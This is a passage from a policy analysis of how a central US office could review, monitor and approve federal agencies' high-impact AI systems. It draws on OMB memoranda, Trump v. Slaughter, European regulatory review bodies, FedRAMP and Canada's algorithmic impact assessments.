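In the US, OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI, including changes in the system, its data and the way people use it. But OMB sees the results only through periodic accountability reviews, the yearly inventory or a special request. If a US system fell as far short of its pilot results as DWP's did, the agency could have the figures for a long time before OMB saw them.

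### When an update becomes a material change

The office needs a way to decide which updates to review. Caputo's test for a material model change covers outcomes, reasoning and affected groups. A shift in how denials are distributed among protected groups can count as a change in outcomes, and an update that improves overall accuracy can still be material if it makes results worse for one group. Caputo adds a fourth factor, the structure of the system, so replacing one kind of model with another might need more scrutiny than retraining the existing one.

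Caputo would set a threshold in advance for changes in outcomes, and an update that crossed it would normally need additional process. Suppose the disability system recommends denying 40 percent of claims, and the office treats a rise of three percentage points or more as material. After an update, the agency compares the last 200 claims under the old version with the first 200 under the new one and finds that the denial rate has risen from 40 to 44 percent.

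This crosses the limit, but the difference is only eight claims. Even if the update had changed nothing, ordinary variation would produce a rise of at least three points 29 percent of the time. An agency that made this comparison every month would get three or four false alarms a year. Small samples also miss real changes:

| Claims checked before and after the update | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of missing a true rise of five points |
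|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 29% | 32% |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 3% | 10% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The larger samples are much more reliable, but by the time the agency has 5,000 results from the new version, 5,000 people have already received its decisions. The agency could do better by running both versions on the same old claims before the update goes live. Then only the claims on which they disagree matter. If they disagreed on 10 of 200 claims, and the disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5 percent.

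This comparison could also reveal a change in reasoning. Suppose that out of 2,000 claims, the new version denies 60 that the old one approved and approves 60 that the old one denied. The denial rate stays the same, but 6 percent of claimants would get a different answer. Caputo suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to see whether that activity has changed on a fixed set of cases. Almost any retraining would change it somewhat, so it would be easier to set a limit on the number of changed answers.

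Each group needs its own limit. If the denial rate rose by 10 points in the second group, which makes up a tenth of claimants, and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall rate would rise by only one point. The office should also compare each update with the version it originally approved. Otherwise, five updates that each added two points could raise the denial rate by 10 points without any of them crossing the limit.

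A large fall in denials should also count, because the system may have started approving people who don't qualify. Crossing the limit shouldn't automatically block an update, because the old version may have been wrong.

A completely new model needs a fuller test even if its results look the same as the old model's. If it made a dangerous error in one claim out of 5,000, a test of 2,000 claims would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the error. Years of experience with the old model would not help much in finding it.

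### Who would keep watch

The agency runs the system every day, so it would have to do most of the monitoring. The central office would see the results and check some of them itself. The work could be divided like this:

| Check | Who does it | What the central office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Log of changes | The agency, with notices from the supplier | Every entry, within two working days |
| Fresh decisions on sampled cases | Agency staff who don't work on the system; inspectors general repeat some | Error rates for each group, every quarter |
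| Rate at which staff overrule the system | The agency, from its case records | Monthly rates for each agency office |
| Incident reports | Staff, claimants and appeal bodies report to the agency | Serious incidents, within three working days |
| Renewal of an expiring approval | The central office | All results since the last approval |
| Suspension | The agency, or the central office if the agency doesn't act | The reason, the start date and the cases affected |

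Caputo's change log would record retraining, new data sources and changes to how the system processes information before or after the model runs. It should also record new tasks and changes to a model's written instructions. If a version turned out to be faulty, the agency could use the log to find the people whose claims that version had handled. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision made with a flawed system could affect millions of people, including many whose claims the flaw had not affected.

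Staff would decide the sampled claims from scratch, without seeing the system's recommendation. Officials disagree with each other, so two people should independently decide some of the claims. When the system writes summaries, there may be no single correct answer to compare them with. The agency could instead check whether an official who reads the full file reaches a different decision from one who reads only the summary.

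The agency could also handle a small random share of claims, perhaps 2 percent, without the system. If a recession changed the kinds of claims people filed, it would affect both groups, so the difference between them would still show the system's effect. Aldy recommends similar comparisons for rules, but an agency can seldom choose at random who has to obey a rule.

The rate at which staff overrule the system is easy to collect but can be misleading. If it falls from 8 percent to 2 percent over a year, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. If 8 percent of the recommendations in the sampled cases are still wrong, staff are catching at most a quarter of the errors. Caputo would also look for officials who never overrule the system, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read the files. For example, a caseworker who approves 240 recommendations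 in an eight-hour day spends an average of two minutes on each.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. One agency might see a strange denial as an isolated mistake, but the central office could notice that three agencies using the same supplier had reported similar ones. But reports and appeals can't replace sampling, because many people who are wrongly denied never complain.

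Approvals should also expire. OIRA's approvals of government forms last at most three years, and AI approvals could have the same limit, or a shorter one for the riskiest systems. At renewal, the office would have evidence from real use that was not available at the first review. If each renewal took five working days, renewing all 445 high-impact systems every three years would require between three and four reviewers. An agency that applies for renewal on time should keep using its system while it waits, so that a backlog at the office does not shut down systems that work well.

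The agency should suspend a system when it exceeds a preset limit on serious harm, and the central office should be able to order this if the agency hesitates. OMB tells agencies to have a fail-safe for high-impact AI when practicable, and to plan how they would stop using a system that performs badly. An agency that has let go of the staff who used to decide claims may have no practical way to stop using the system. It could return to the last approved version, but only if the supplier still offers it. Before approving a system, the office should ask the agency to show that it can operate without the system for a few weeks.

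### Whether this would freeze useful updates

Caputo accepts that requiring a full review of every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI. If a supplier improved its model every month and each review took 75 working days, the agency would fall further behind with every update. Claimants would keep getting decisions from a version with known errors, and a security hole could stay open while reviewers studied the fix.

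Most updates should therefore need only a notice to the office and a log entry, with the results of the comparison on old claims attached. The office would review an update only if it crossed a limit or replaced the model. If the 445 systems each had 12 updates a year, a one-day review of every update would take about 24 reviewers. If 5 percent of the updates needed a five-day review and the rest needed almost no time, about six reviewers would be enough. Urgent security repairs could go live immediately, with the test results to follow.

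This works only if agencies report updates and test them honestly. An agency might keep an update just below the limit or split it in two, although comparing every version with the approved one would make splitting less useful. The office should also run some comparisons itself, using its own secret test cases.

Caputo is less clear about what should happen after a material change. In one place he asks only for an updated Dossier and a notice, but he also argues that an update in effect amends the agency's rule if it materially changes the standard the agency applies, and should then go through the existing legal process for amendments. If the agency made the rule through notice and comment, that process could take far longer than the model's useful life.

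Caputo would scale the requirements to the significance of the change, but he does not say which changes would require full rulemaking. One option is to require it when an update changes who is entitled to a benefit. If a new version reads medical records more accurately under the same eligibility rules, notice and a test should be enough. If it starts denying people for a reason not in the eligibility rules, the agency should switch it off and either change the rules or fix the model before using it again.

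## Where the office sits and who controls it

Agencies cooperate with OIRA largely because its administrator works for the president, who also chooses the agencies' heads. But OIRA's aims change with each election, as they did when President Trump restored the old discount rates and told agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. An AI office that reported to the president would get the same cooperation from agencies, but its aims would also change with each election.

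Even a president may yield to an agency over a rule. Douglas Ginsburg, who ran OIRA in 1984 and 1985, gives an example in his Regulatory Review essay *The Role of the White House in Regulatory Reform*. An agency head appealed OIRA's rejection of a rule all the way to Reagan and said he would resign unless the rule went out. Reagan gave in to avoid a fight in the press and in Congress. The agency's staff had worked on the rule for years and had made commitments to congressional committees, so it was hard to stop at the last moment.

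Ginsburg's remedy was to involve the White House earlier. Reagan ordered agency heads to send OIRA a yearly plan listing everything that might someday lead to a rule, including early studies. The first plan, in 1985, was more than 600 pages long. The commerce secretary told Ginsburg that the plan had let him cancel several projects he would not otherwise have known about. Clinton revoked the order in 1993 and asked for less detail.

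An AI office would have the same timing problem. Refusing a system is expensive for everyone once an agency has signed a contract and retrained its staff, so the office should receive a yearly list of the high-risk systems agencies plan to buy.

### Whose decision is it?

Ginsburg and Christopher DeMuth, his predecessor at OIRA, defended central review in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. They argued that agencies have their own programs to protect, while the president answers to the whole country and can weigh one agency's goals against another's. Elena Kagan, a former Clinton aide who is now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that presidential direction made agencies more accountable and more effective. Her reading of the statutes was that when Congress gives a power to an official the president can fire at will, it normally leaves the president free to direct that official. She did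 not think the Constitution required such direction.

In the same volume as DeMuth and Ginsburg, the lawyer Alan Morrison urged Congress to remove OMB from rulemaking altogether. The legal scholar Peter Strauss made a narrower objection, similar to Heinzerling's. He argued that when Congress gives a decision to an official, the president may supervise that official but may not take over the decision. Blumstein (2001), in *Regulatory Review by the Executive Office of the President*, supported presidential control but thought the dispute was fundamentally political rather than legal.

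For AI, the answer probably depends on what the office controls. Statutes rarely specify which software an agency must use, so a president who sets testing requirements takes little authority from anyone else. But Congress gave disability decisions to the commissioner of Social Security. If the AI office told the commissioner how much medical evidence a model should require, it would be making part of those decisions, and Strauss's objection would apply.

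The first President Bush nominated Blumstein to run OIRA in 1990, but the nomination stalled during negotiations with Congress over how much OIRA should disclose, and the Senate never voted on it. Bush left the post empty for the rest of his term, and much of its authority moved to a council under the vice president. If the Senate blocked the head of an AI office, a president could similarly move the work elsewhere, unless a statute specified who had to do it.

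Political control causes more trouble when it extends to the evidence. Wagner (2015), in *A Place for Agency Expertise*, accepts that politics belongs in science-based rules, because science often leaves a wide range of defensible answers. But she criticizes White House staff for rewriting technical explanations after outside scientists and the public have commented on them, usually without leaving a record of the changes. She prefers a process EPA developed, which shields scientific staff from political officials at some stages and involves those officials at others. An AI office could do the same by having its testers publish a system's error rates before any political appointee decides whether those rates are acceptable.

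### Bringing in the independent agencies

In 2001, Blumstein described near-agreement that presidents should leave the independent commissions alone. Executive Order 14215 ended that practice in February 2025. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), dated April 17, gave bodies such as the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until April 21 to comply fully. They had to submit their planned rules and guidance documents so that OIRA could decide which were significant. During a review, they had to conduct all discussions with other agencies and the White House through OIRA. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks.

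OIRA's quick early reviews of these agencies' rules may mean that OIRA had few objections, or that the agencies avoided proposing anything the White House would dislike. They had reason to be careful, because Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

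One of those commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The law creating the FTC allowed a president to dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the US Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices overruled that case in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him, and that he can hold them to account only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which the majority considered executive.

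An office that could forbid the Department of Veterans Affairs to use a diagnostic system would very likely be exercising executive power too. Unlike the FTC, it would deal with other agencies rather than private companies, but it would control how the executive branch does its work, which the majority regards as the president's job. Congress therefore probably cannot give an office the power to block agencies' AI and also prevent the president from dismissing its head.

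The ruling leaves a few exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on the same day, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow. A new AI office would have no such history to rely on. The justices also left open whether the ruling applies to specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court.

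The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and it distinguished executive power from powers to investigate and inform. A body that tested agencies' AI and reported the results to Congress might therefore have a head protected from removal, as long as it could not stop agencies from using a system. The Court did not say exactly where investigating ends and executing begins. It also warned that officials shielded from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Kagan, who joined the dissent. A testing body under Congress could face pressure from legislators who want a system from a supplier in their district to pass.

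It is also unclear which lower-ranking officials the ruling covers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling did not address officials whom agency heads appoint, and that it may affect civil service protections. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger called its language "exceptionally broad" in the ABA Journal. Caputo points out that the government has separately created a class of career policy jobs whose holders it can dismiss at will. If an AI office's testers held such jobs, they could lose them for reporting an unwelcome error rate.

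Congress can still control procedure. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural statutes such as the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress could therefore require tests, deadlines and publication, no matter who ran the office. It could also require a minimum number of votes.

Suppose a five-member board needed four votes to clear a system. If the president dismissed two members, the board could clear nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements, so a president who wanted to deploy AI quickly would have a reason to keep the members. If the board instead needed four votes to object, dismissing two members would let every system through. The first rule protects the board better, but it would also delay good systems whenever seats were vacant.

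### Three European review bodies

European governments have tried a weaker kind of central review, in which experts judge the analysis behind a proposal but cannot veto the proposal itself:

| | UK Regulatory Policy Committee | EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Germany's Normenkontrollrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts from business and academia | A chair, four European Commission officials and four outsiders | Ten part-time members with five-year terms |
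| Does it publish its opinions? | Yes | Yes, with the final proposal | Yes, attached to the bill |
| Are they binding? | No | A proposal normally needs a positive opinion, but the commissioners can go ahead without one | No |
| Negative opinions | 30 percent of first submissions in 2024–25 | Often a third or more of first drafts | Formal objections are rare |
| What usually follows | The department revises its analysis | The Commission's staff revise and resubmit | The bill goes to parliament with the criticism attached |

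The British figures show that advice can improve documents. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Corporate Report* for 2024–25, 23 submissions failed at first, and 20 of them passed after the department revised them. Only 6 of 122 assessments since 2023 have ended with a failing grade, according to the committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). The committee awards these grades itself, so they don't show whether the policies improved.

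Advice has much less effect on proposals that ministers badly want. In 2024–25, the committee published notices about 11 measures that had reached Parliament without its opinion, including major bills on employment, planning and renters' rights. The government published its analysis of the employment bill before the committee had finished checking it. The committee then failed the analysis, but the bill still became law in December 2025.

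The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has similar limits. Its *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* gave a negative opinion on the analysis for a telecommunications proposal and required revisions. Its *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, a second opinion, was positive with reservations. The Commission later proposed both laws.

The Commission can also avoid the board's review by not writing an impact assessment. RegWatchEurope, a network of national review bodies, studied six packages that the Commission presented in 2025 to simplify EU law. The packages covered more than 50 existing laws, and none came with an impact assessment.

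An office's aims can change even when its members are independent. When a new British government took office in 2010 and promised to remove a burden on business for each one it added, the Regulatory Policy Committee began checking the resulting savings as well, according to its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024). The Normenkontrollrat has had its own statute since 2006, but successive governments have moved it from the chancellor's office to the justice ministry and then to a new ministry for digital affairs.

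In March 2026, a finance ministry official told legislators that the government was considering abolishing the British committee and was examining whether it had slowed reforms (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*). Eight business groups objected, according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*. The Royal Statistical Society estimated that abolition would probably save only about £500,000 a year. The committee has continued to criticize the government. Gibson (2026) complained in May, in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, that departments were falling behind on reviews of existing regulations, and the committee repeated the complaint in November.

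An AI office with only advisory power would probably have a similar record. Agencies would correct many faulty tests once the office pointed them out. The office would have the least influence over systems the government had already promised to the public, which are often the largest.

### Promoting AI and judging it

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 tells agencies to adopt AI faster and also sets safeguards for its use. If OMB housed the review office, its officials would be judging systems they had urged agencies to buy. Even an honest official may read an ambiguous test result generously when superiors want more AI in use.

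In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Sam Relins and Daniel Birks argue that reviewers of police AI should be independent of the government as well as of police forces and suppliers. They cite a British government review that put the unrealized savings from fully digitizing public services, with AI as a central part, at more than £45 billion a year. A government that has promised savings on this scale has a lot to lose if reviewers find that the technology doesn't work. Without independent reviewers, Relins and Birks expect reviews to "safety-wash" decisions that officials have already made for other reasons.

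A president has some reason to want honest reviews, since voters may blame the White House if a faulty system cuts off thousands of people's benefits. But the savings from such a system can appear in this year's budget, while the wrongful denials may take years to come to light, perhaps under another president.

Independence creates a different bias, toward delay and refusal. If an independent reviewer approves a system that goes wrong, everyone will know who approved it, but if the reviewer holds up a good system for a year, the people whom staff wrongly turn down in the meantime are unlikely to blame the reviewer or even know about the review. The office should therefore have to publish an estimate of the harm from its delays and refusals alongside the harm it has prevented. This would be useful wherever the office sat, but especially if nobody could dismiss its head for being too slow.

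### One office or several

Relins and Birks propose a national body for general-purpose AI in policing. It would pool people who can design good tests, because such people are scarce and few police forces can check a supplier's claims. It could refuse a use, attach conditions, order new tests when a model changed and suspend an earlier approval. Relins and Birks recognize that this body might become the only one able to check its own work, so they would have it publish its methods and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes.

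They acknowledge that no country has a body with all of these features. Britain recently set up Police.AI, a national center for AI in policing, but they don't think it meets all of their conditions. Their proposal would also be hard to copy in the United States, where most police officers work for cities, counties and states. A federal office could review the FBI's systems but would need other legal authority, or conditions on grants, to review those of a city's police department.

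The proposal supports specialization in one respect. A tester who knows how police use an incident summary will notice omissions that a generalist would miss, and testing medical systems requires the same kind of knowledge. But the argument that testers are scarce favors a single office. If every field had its own office, the offices would compete for the same recruits, and each might separately test the same underlying model.

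Splitting the staff would also lengthen the wait. Take the 30 reviewers from the earlier example, each needing 15 working days for a system, and divide them into five offices of six. The same queue formula gives these average times from submission to decision:

| Share of capacity in use | One office of 30 | Five offices of six |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 working days | 21 working days |
| 95% | 22 working days | 58 working days |

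As before, the formula assumes that every reviewer in an office can handle any of its systems, which slightly favors the single office.

Separate offices might be harder for one supplier to win over, and a mistake by one would not spread to every field. But they could set different limits for the same product, and an agency that uses one system for both immigration and policing could choose the more lenient office. One office with shared testers and separate panels for medicine, policing and benefits would keep most of the advantages of both. The testers would measure how a model performs, and the relevant panel would decide whether that performance is good enough for the particular use.

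### Choosing a location and a legal basis

There are three main options for the office that makes the final decision:

| | Office inside OMB | Separate executive agency | Body created by statute, with fixed duties and its own budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it would start | The president could create it by order within weeks | Congress would normally have to create and fund it | Congress would have to pass a detailed law |
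| Why agencies would obey | OMB examines their budgets, and the president can back it | The president would have to support it in disputes | The law would require clearance, and courts could enforce it |
| Separation from AI promotion | Weak | Better, if it had no duty to promote AI | Better, and the law could forbid such a duty |
| How a president could weaken it | Issue a new order | Dismiss its head or propose a smaller budget | Dismiss its head or leave posts vacant, though its duties would remain |

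A separate agency would be less independent than it looks. After *Slaughter*, its head would be as easy for the president to dismiss as OIRA's administrator is, and the agency would lack OMB's influence over budgets. A separate agency would make the most sense if OMB's role in promoting AI proved incompatible with fair reviews.

A budget of its own would help the third option only to a degree. Congress would set the amount, but OMB controls apportionment, the release of money to agencies over the year. Clark notes that the 2025 order has a section on apportionments for the independent agencies.

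Where the office sits is partly separate from its legal basis. Congress created OIRA by statute and put it inside OMB, and it could do the same with an AI review office. A law could set the office's duties, deadlines and disclosure rules while leaving it close enough to the president for agencies to take it seriously.

The best arrangement would probably divide the work between two bodies. Congress would create a small testing body that reported to it and had no power to block a system. A decision office inside OMB could refuse a system or attach conditions. The president could dismiss the head of the decision office, and so would keep control of the decision, but could not dismiss the head of the testing body or change the test results. If the decision office approved a system despite a bad result, it would have to publish its reasons alongside the result.

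Agencies, especially in law enforcement, might refuse to give a congressional body access to their systems, so the statute should make access for testing a condition of using a high-risk system. It should also give the testers a deadline. Without one, they could in effect veto a system by not reporting, and a court might decide that they were exercising executive power. If they missed the deadline, the decision office could allow a limited trial while they finished.

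If Congress did not act, a president could set up a rougher version by executive order, with the testers in a different department from OMB. A later president could abolish it the same way, and the testers would have no special protection from dismissal. But if the testers published every result before the decision office met, a president could hide a bad result only by stopping publication, which outsiders would notice.

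## Central checks already applied to government technology and AI

No government office yet reviews agencies' AI the way OIRA reviews rules, but four existing arrangements each do part of the job:

| | Who submits what | Who checks it | How long it takes | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's AI memoranda | Agencies list their AI uses and safeguards | The agency itself, with OMB looking afterwards | Agencies don't wait for clearance | OMB tells agencies to stop non-compliant uses but leaves them to judge compliance |
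| FedRAMP | Cloud suppliers send security files | A private assessor, then government reviewers | Often over a year in the past, recently much less | Agencies are not supposed to use unapproved services |
| Canada's impact assessment | Departments score their own systems | Outside experts, for riskier systems | No fixed period | Cabinet ministers must approve systems at the highest level |
| US tests of private models | Companies volunteer unreleased models | Security and standards agencies | Up to 30 days | None |

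### Whether agencies met OMB's deadlines

OMB has twice given agencies a deadline for putting safeguards on risky AI. In March 2024, its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set the first deadline, December 1 of that year. Agencies that needed longer had to ask OMB for an extension by October 15, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

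MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that the inventory OMB published that December listed 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, and that OMB had extended the deadline for 206 of them by up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks. The number of these uses later rose to 351. Even if none of the added uses had an extension, OMB had postponed the deadline for 59 percent of the total.

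These extensions are the closest OMB has come to clearing AI systems one at a time, because it could have denied them. It probably didn't spend long on each one. If most requests arrived around October 15, OMB had about 47 days to decide on 206 uses, or more than four a day.

M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025 and gave agencies another year, until April 3, 2026. The deadline had therefore slipped by 16 months. The best count of what agencies had done comes from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies the answers in OMB's consolidated file for the 445 high-impact uses:

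| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Does not apply | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported completing tests for 10 percent of high-impact uses and impact assessments for 8 percent. Among the uses for which they gave any answer, the figures were 35 and 29 percent.

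These numbers probably understate what agencies had done by the deadline. An agency that left an answer blank may still have done the test. Many of the 445 systems were still in development, and agencies don't have to finish testing a system until they deploy it. But even among deployed high-impact uses, Brookings found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information.

OMB's file also seems to miss updates that agencies made around the deadline and afterwards. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and said it had complied. If OMB's file lacks those answers and the department had finished every test, the number of tested systems would rise from 45 to 135. People outside government can't tell from the file whether that happened.

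### What agencies did when the deadline came

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, and the State Department retired one it had been piloting. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy did so for two general-purpose assistants at a national laboratory, and the EPA did so for a records management system. These changes may well have been corrections, since records management software doesn't sound dangerous, but no outside reviewer had to confirm that they were.

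Agencies had made more worrying changes before the deadline. Brookings matched just over 200 uses that agencies had listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with entries in the 2025 inventory. Agencies kept the stricter label for 175 of them and dropped it for 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One group of these tools helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also added the label to eight uses.

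Some agencies' statements didn't match their own records. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Justice Department, which had 114 high-impact uses, had not posted an update when FedScoop published its article.

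Waivers mattered very little. The only one FedScoop described covers a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. In *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists reviewed four agencies' compliance plans. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to grant no waivers, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration (GSA) had not disclosed whether they had any.

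M-24-10 and M-25-21 both allow a waiver when a safeguard would be an "unacceptable impediment" to an agency's work, so this ground probably didn't make waivers easier to justify in 2025, as Langevin thinks it did. Langevin's other comparisons are more convincing. The 2024 memorandum gave independent review to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, while the 2025 one allows any reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system. The 2025 memorandum also lets agencies decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess a system.

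### What auditors found, and what OMB did

Inspectors general have started to check what agencies report about their AI. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better ways to classify them (Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The Internal Revenue Service did report high-impact models, and auditors found that it kept inconsistent records of how staff had checked data quality (Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

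DHS's disclosures show that a completed form can reveal little. FedScoop (2026) reported that the department published its safeguards in July 2026, months late. One of its high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to identify people from photographs of their faces. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), ICE states in its entry that it has enough monitoring but gives no results or error rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates.

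GAO found in February that the DHS inventory contained the required information. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because GAO checked whether DHS had filled in the fields, not whether its systems worked. An AI review office that only checked for complete files would also fail to assess whether the systems worked.

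DHS has also given itself more room to make exceptions. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so it can't remove OMB's safeguards. But Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson that it needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. OMB's memorandum sets stricter conditions for the waivers it allows.

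OMB has shown little public sign of pressing agencies to fill the gaps. It published the consolidated file with about 70 percent of the safeguard answers missing, and FedScoop's account of the deadline mentions no case in which OMB told an agency to switch a system off. OMB may have done more in private, through its requests for documents and its council of chief AI officers. When GAO sent OMB a draft report on AI and privacy that recommended two improvements to OMB's guidance, OMB did not comment.

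Agencies may lack the people to do better. Langevin notes that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025 and that many recently hired AI specialists were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of that year. If agencies can't find testers, they would mostly respond to a stricter deadline by switching off or relabelling more systems. A central office could help by doing some of the testing itself, though it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

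### FedRAMP and approvals that agencies can reuse

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers instead of a federal agency's own. OMB created it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same supplier from scratch. GSA, which does much of the government's buying, runs it.

A supplier describes its security controls, typically more than 300, and pays an accredited private assessor to test them. Until 2024, it could then either persuade an agency to sponsor it and authorize the service or apply to the Joint Authorization Board, which consisted of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, DHS and GSA. In its later years the board took on only about a dozen services a year. A good product could therefore fail to reach agencies without anyone refusing it, because no agency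 would sponsor it and the board had no room.

The board's early approvals often took a year or more. In 2016 FedRAMP redesigned the board's approval process, aiming for less than six months. The security checks caused only part of the delay. Suppliers also often submitted incomplete files, which reviewers sent back for more work.

Agencies can reuse approvals under FedRAMP, the federal program for assessing the security of cloud services. Congress put the program into law in 2022 and told agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate, though each agency still decides whether the service suits its own needs. Reuse would save an AI office a lot of work too. Suppose ten agencies want to use the same model and a full review of each use takes 15 working days, for a total of 150. If ten of the 15 days went to tests that apply to every use, the office could run those tests once and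 spend five days on each agency's use, for a total of 60.

The saving would be smaller if most of the work depended on how each agency used the system. Encryption protects a veteran's medical file and a farmer's loan application in much the same way, but a model that summarizes loan applications well may miss something important in a medical file.

Agencies also bypassed FedRAMP. In 2019 GAO surveyed 24 agencies, and 15 said they didn't always use the program. One reported 90 cloud services that had not gone through it, and the other 14 reported a total of 157. GAO found that OMB had required agencies to use FedRAMP but had not effectively monitored whether they did. FedRAMP thus had the same enforcement problem as the AI memoranda, even though its trigger is clearer. It is much easier to tell whether a service runs in the cloud than whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

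OMB replaced the joint board in 2024 with one that sets policy and leaves individual approvals to others. In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, in which suppliers demonstrate much of their security through automated checks and don't need an agency sponsor. By that summer, GSA said it had approved more than 100 services in the fiscal year, over twice the previous year's total, and that its final reviews took about five weeks instead of more than a year. Most of those approvals still came through the older agency route, so they resulted more from clearing a backlog than from the new method. GSA's figures measure speed and don't show whether reviewers caught as many weaknesses as before.

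FedRAMP requires more after approval than OIRA does. Suppliers must scan for weaknesses every month and be reassessed every year. They used to need permission before making a significant change, which could delay improvements, including those to security. In 2025 FedRAMP began moving to a system in which suppliers give notice before major changes and after smaller ones. Caputo's proposal for material model changes would work similarly. FedRAMP's experience suggests that requiring permission for every large update is hard to sustain, even for software whose behavior is easier to predict than a model's.

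The private assessors are the weakest part of the design. A supplier chooses and pays its own assessor, who may be lenient to keep the customer. Accreditation limits this risk, but an AI office that used the same arrangement should repeat some of the tests itself, on cases the assessor has not seen.

### Canada's questionnaire and outside reviewers

Canada has required impact assessments for automated decisions longer than the United States has. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it applies even when a human makes the final decision. It exempts national security systems.

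Before using such a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a set of roughly 100 questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and the directive sets duties for each level. From Level II upwards, the department must get a peer review from an outside expert, such as an academic, a specialist in another government body or a contractor. A Level IV system needs two experts. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system.

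The tool takes 15 percent off a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80 percent of the available points for safeguards. This deduction would move a system that scored 58 percent from Level III, which starts just above 50 percent, to Level II, where it would no longer need the senior official's approval. Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, but the department gives its own answers, so it can lower the level of scrutiny by describing its safeguards generously.

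Peer review can catch some of this, since the expert sees more than the score. Canadian departments must also publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The US memoranda require neither an outside expert nor a published review. But a Canadian department chooses its own reviewer from a long list of acceptable types, so it could look for a friendly expert if it wanted an easy review. The reviewer also only gives advice and can't block anything.

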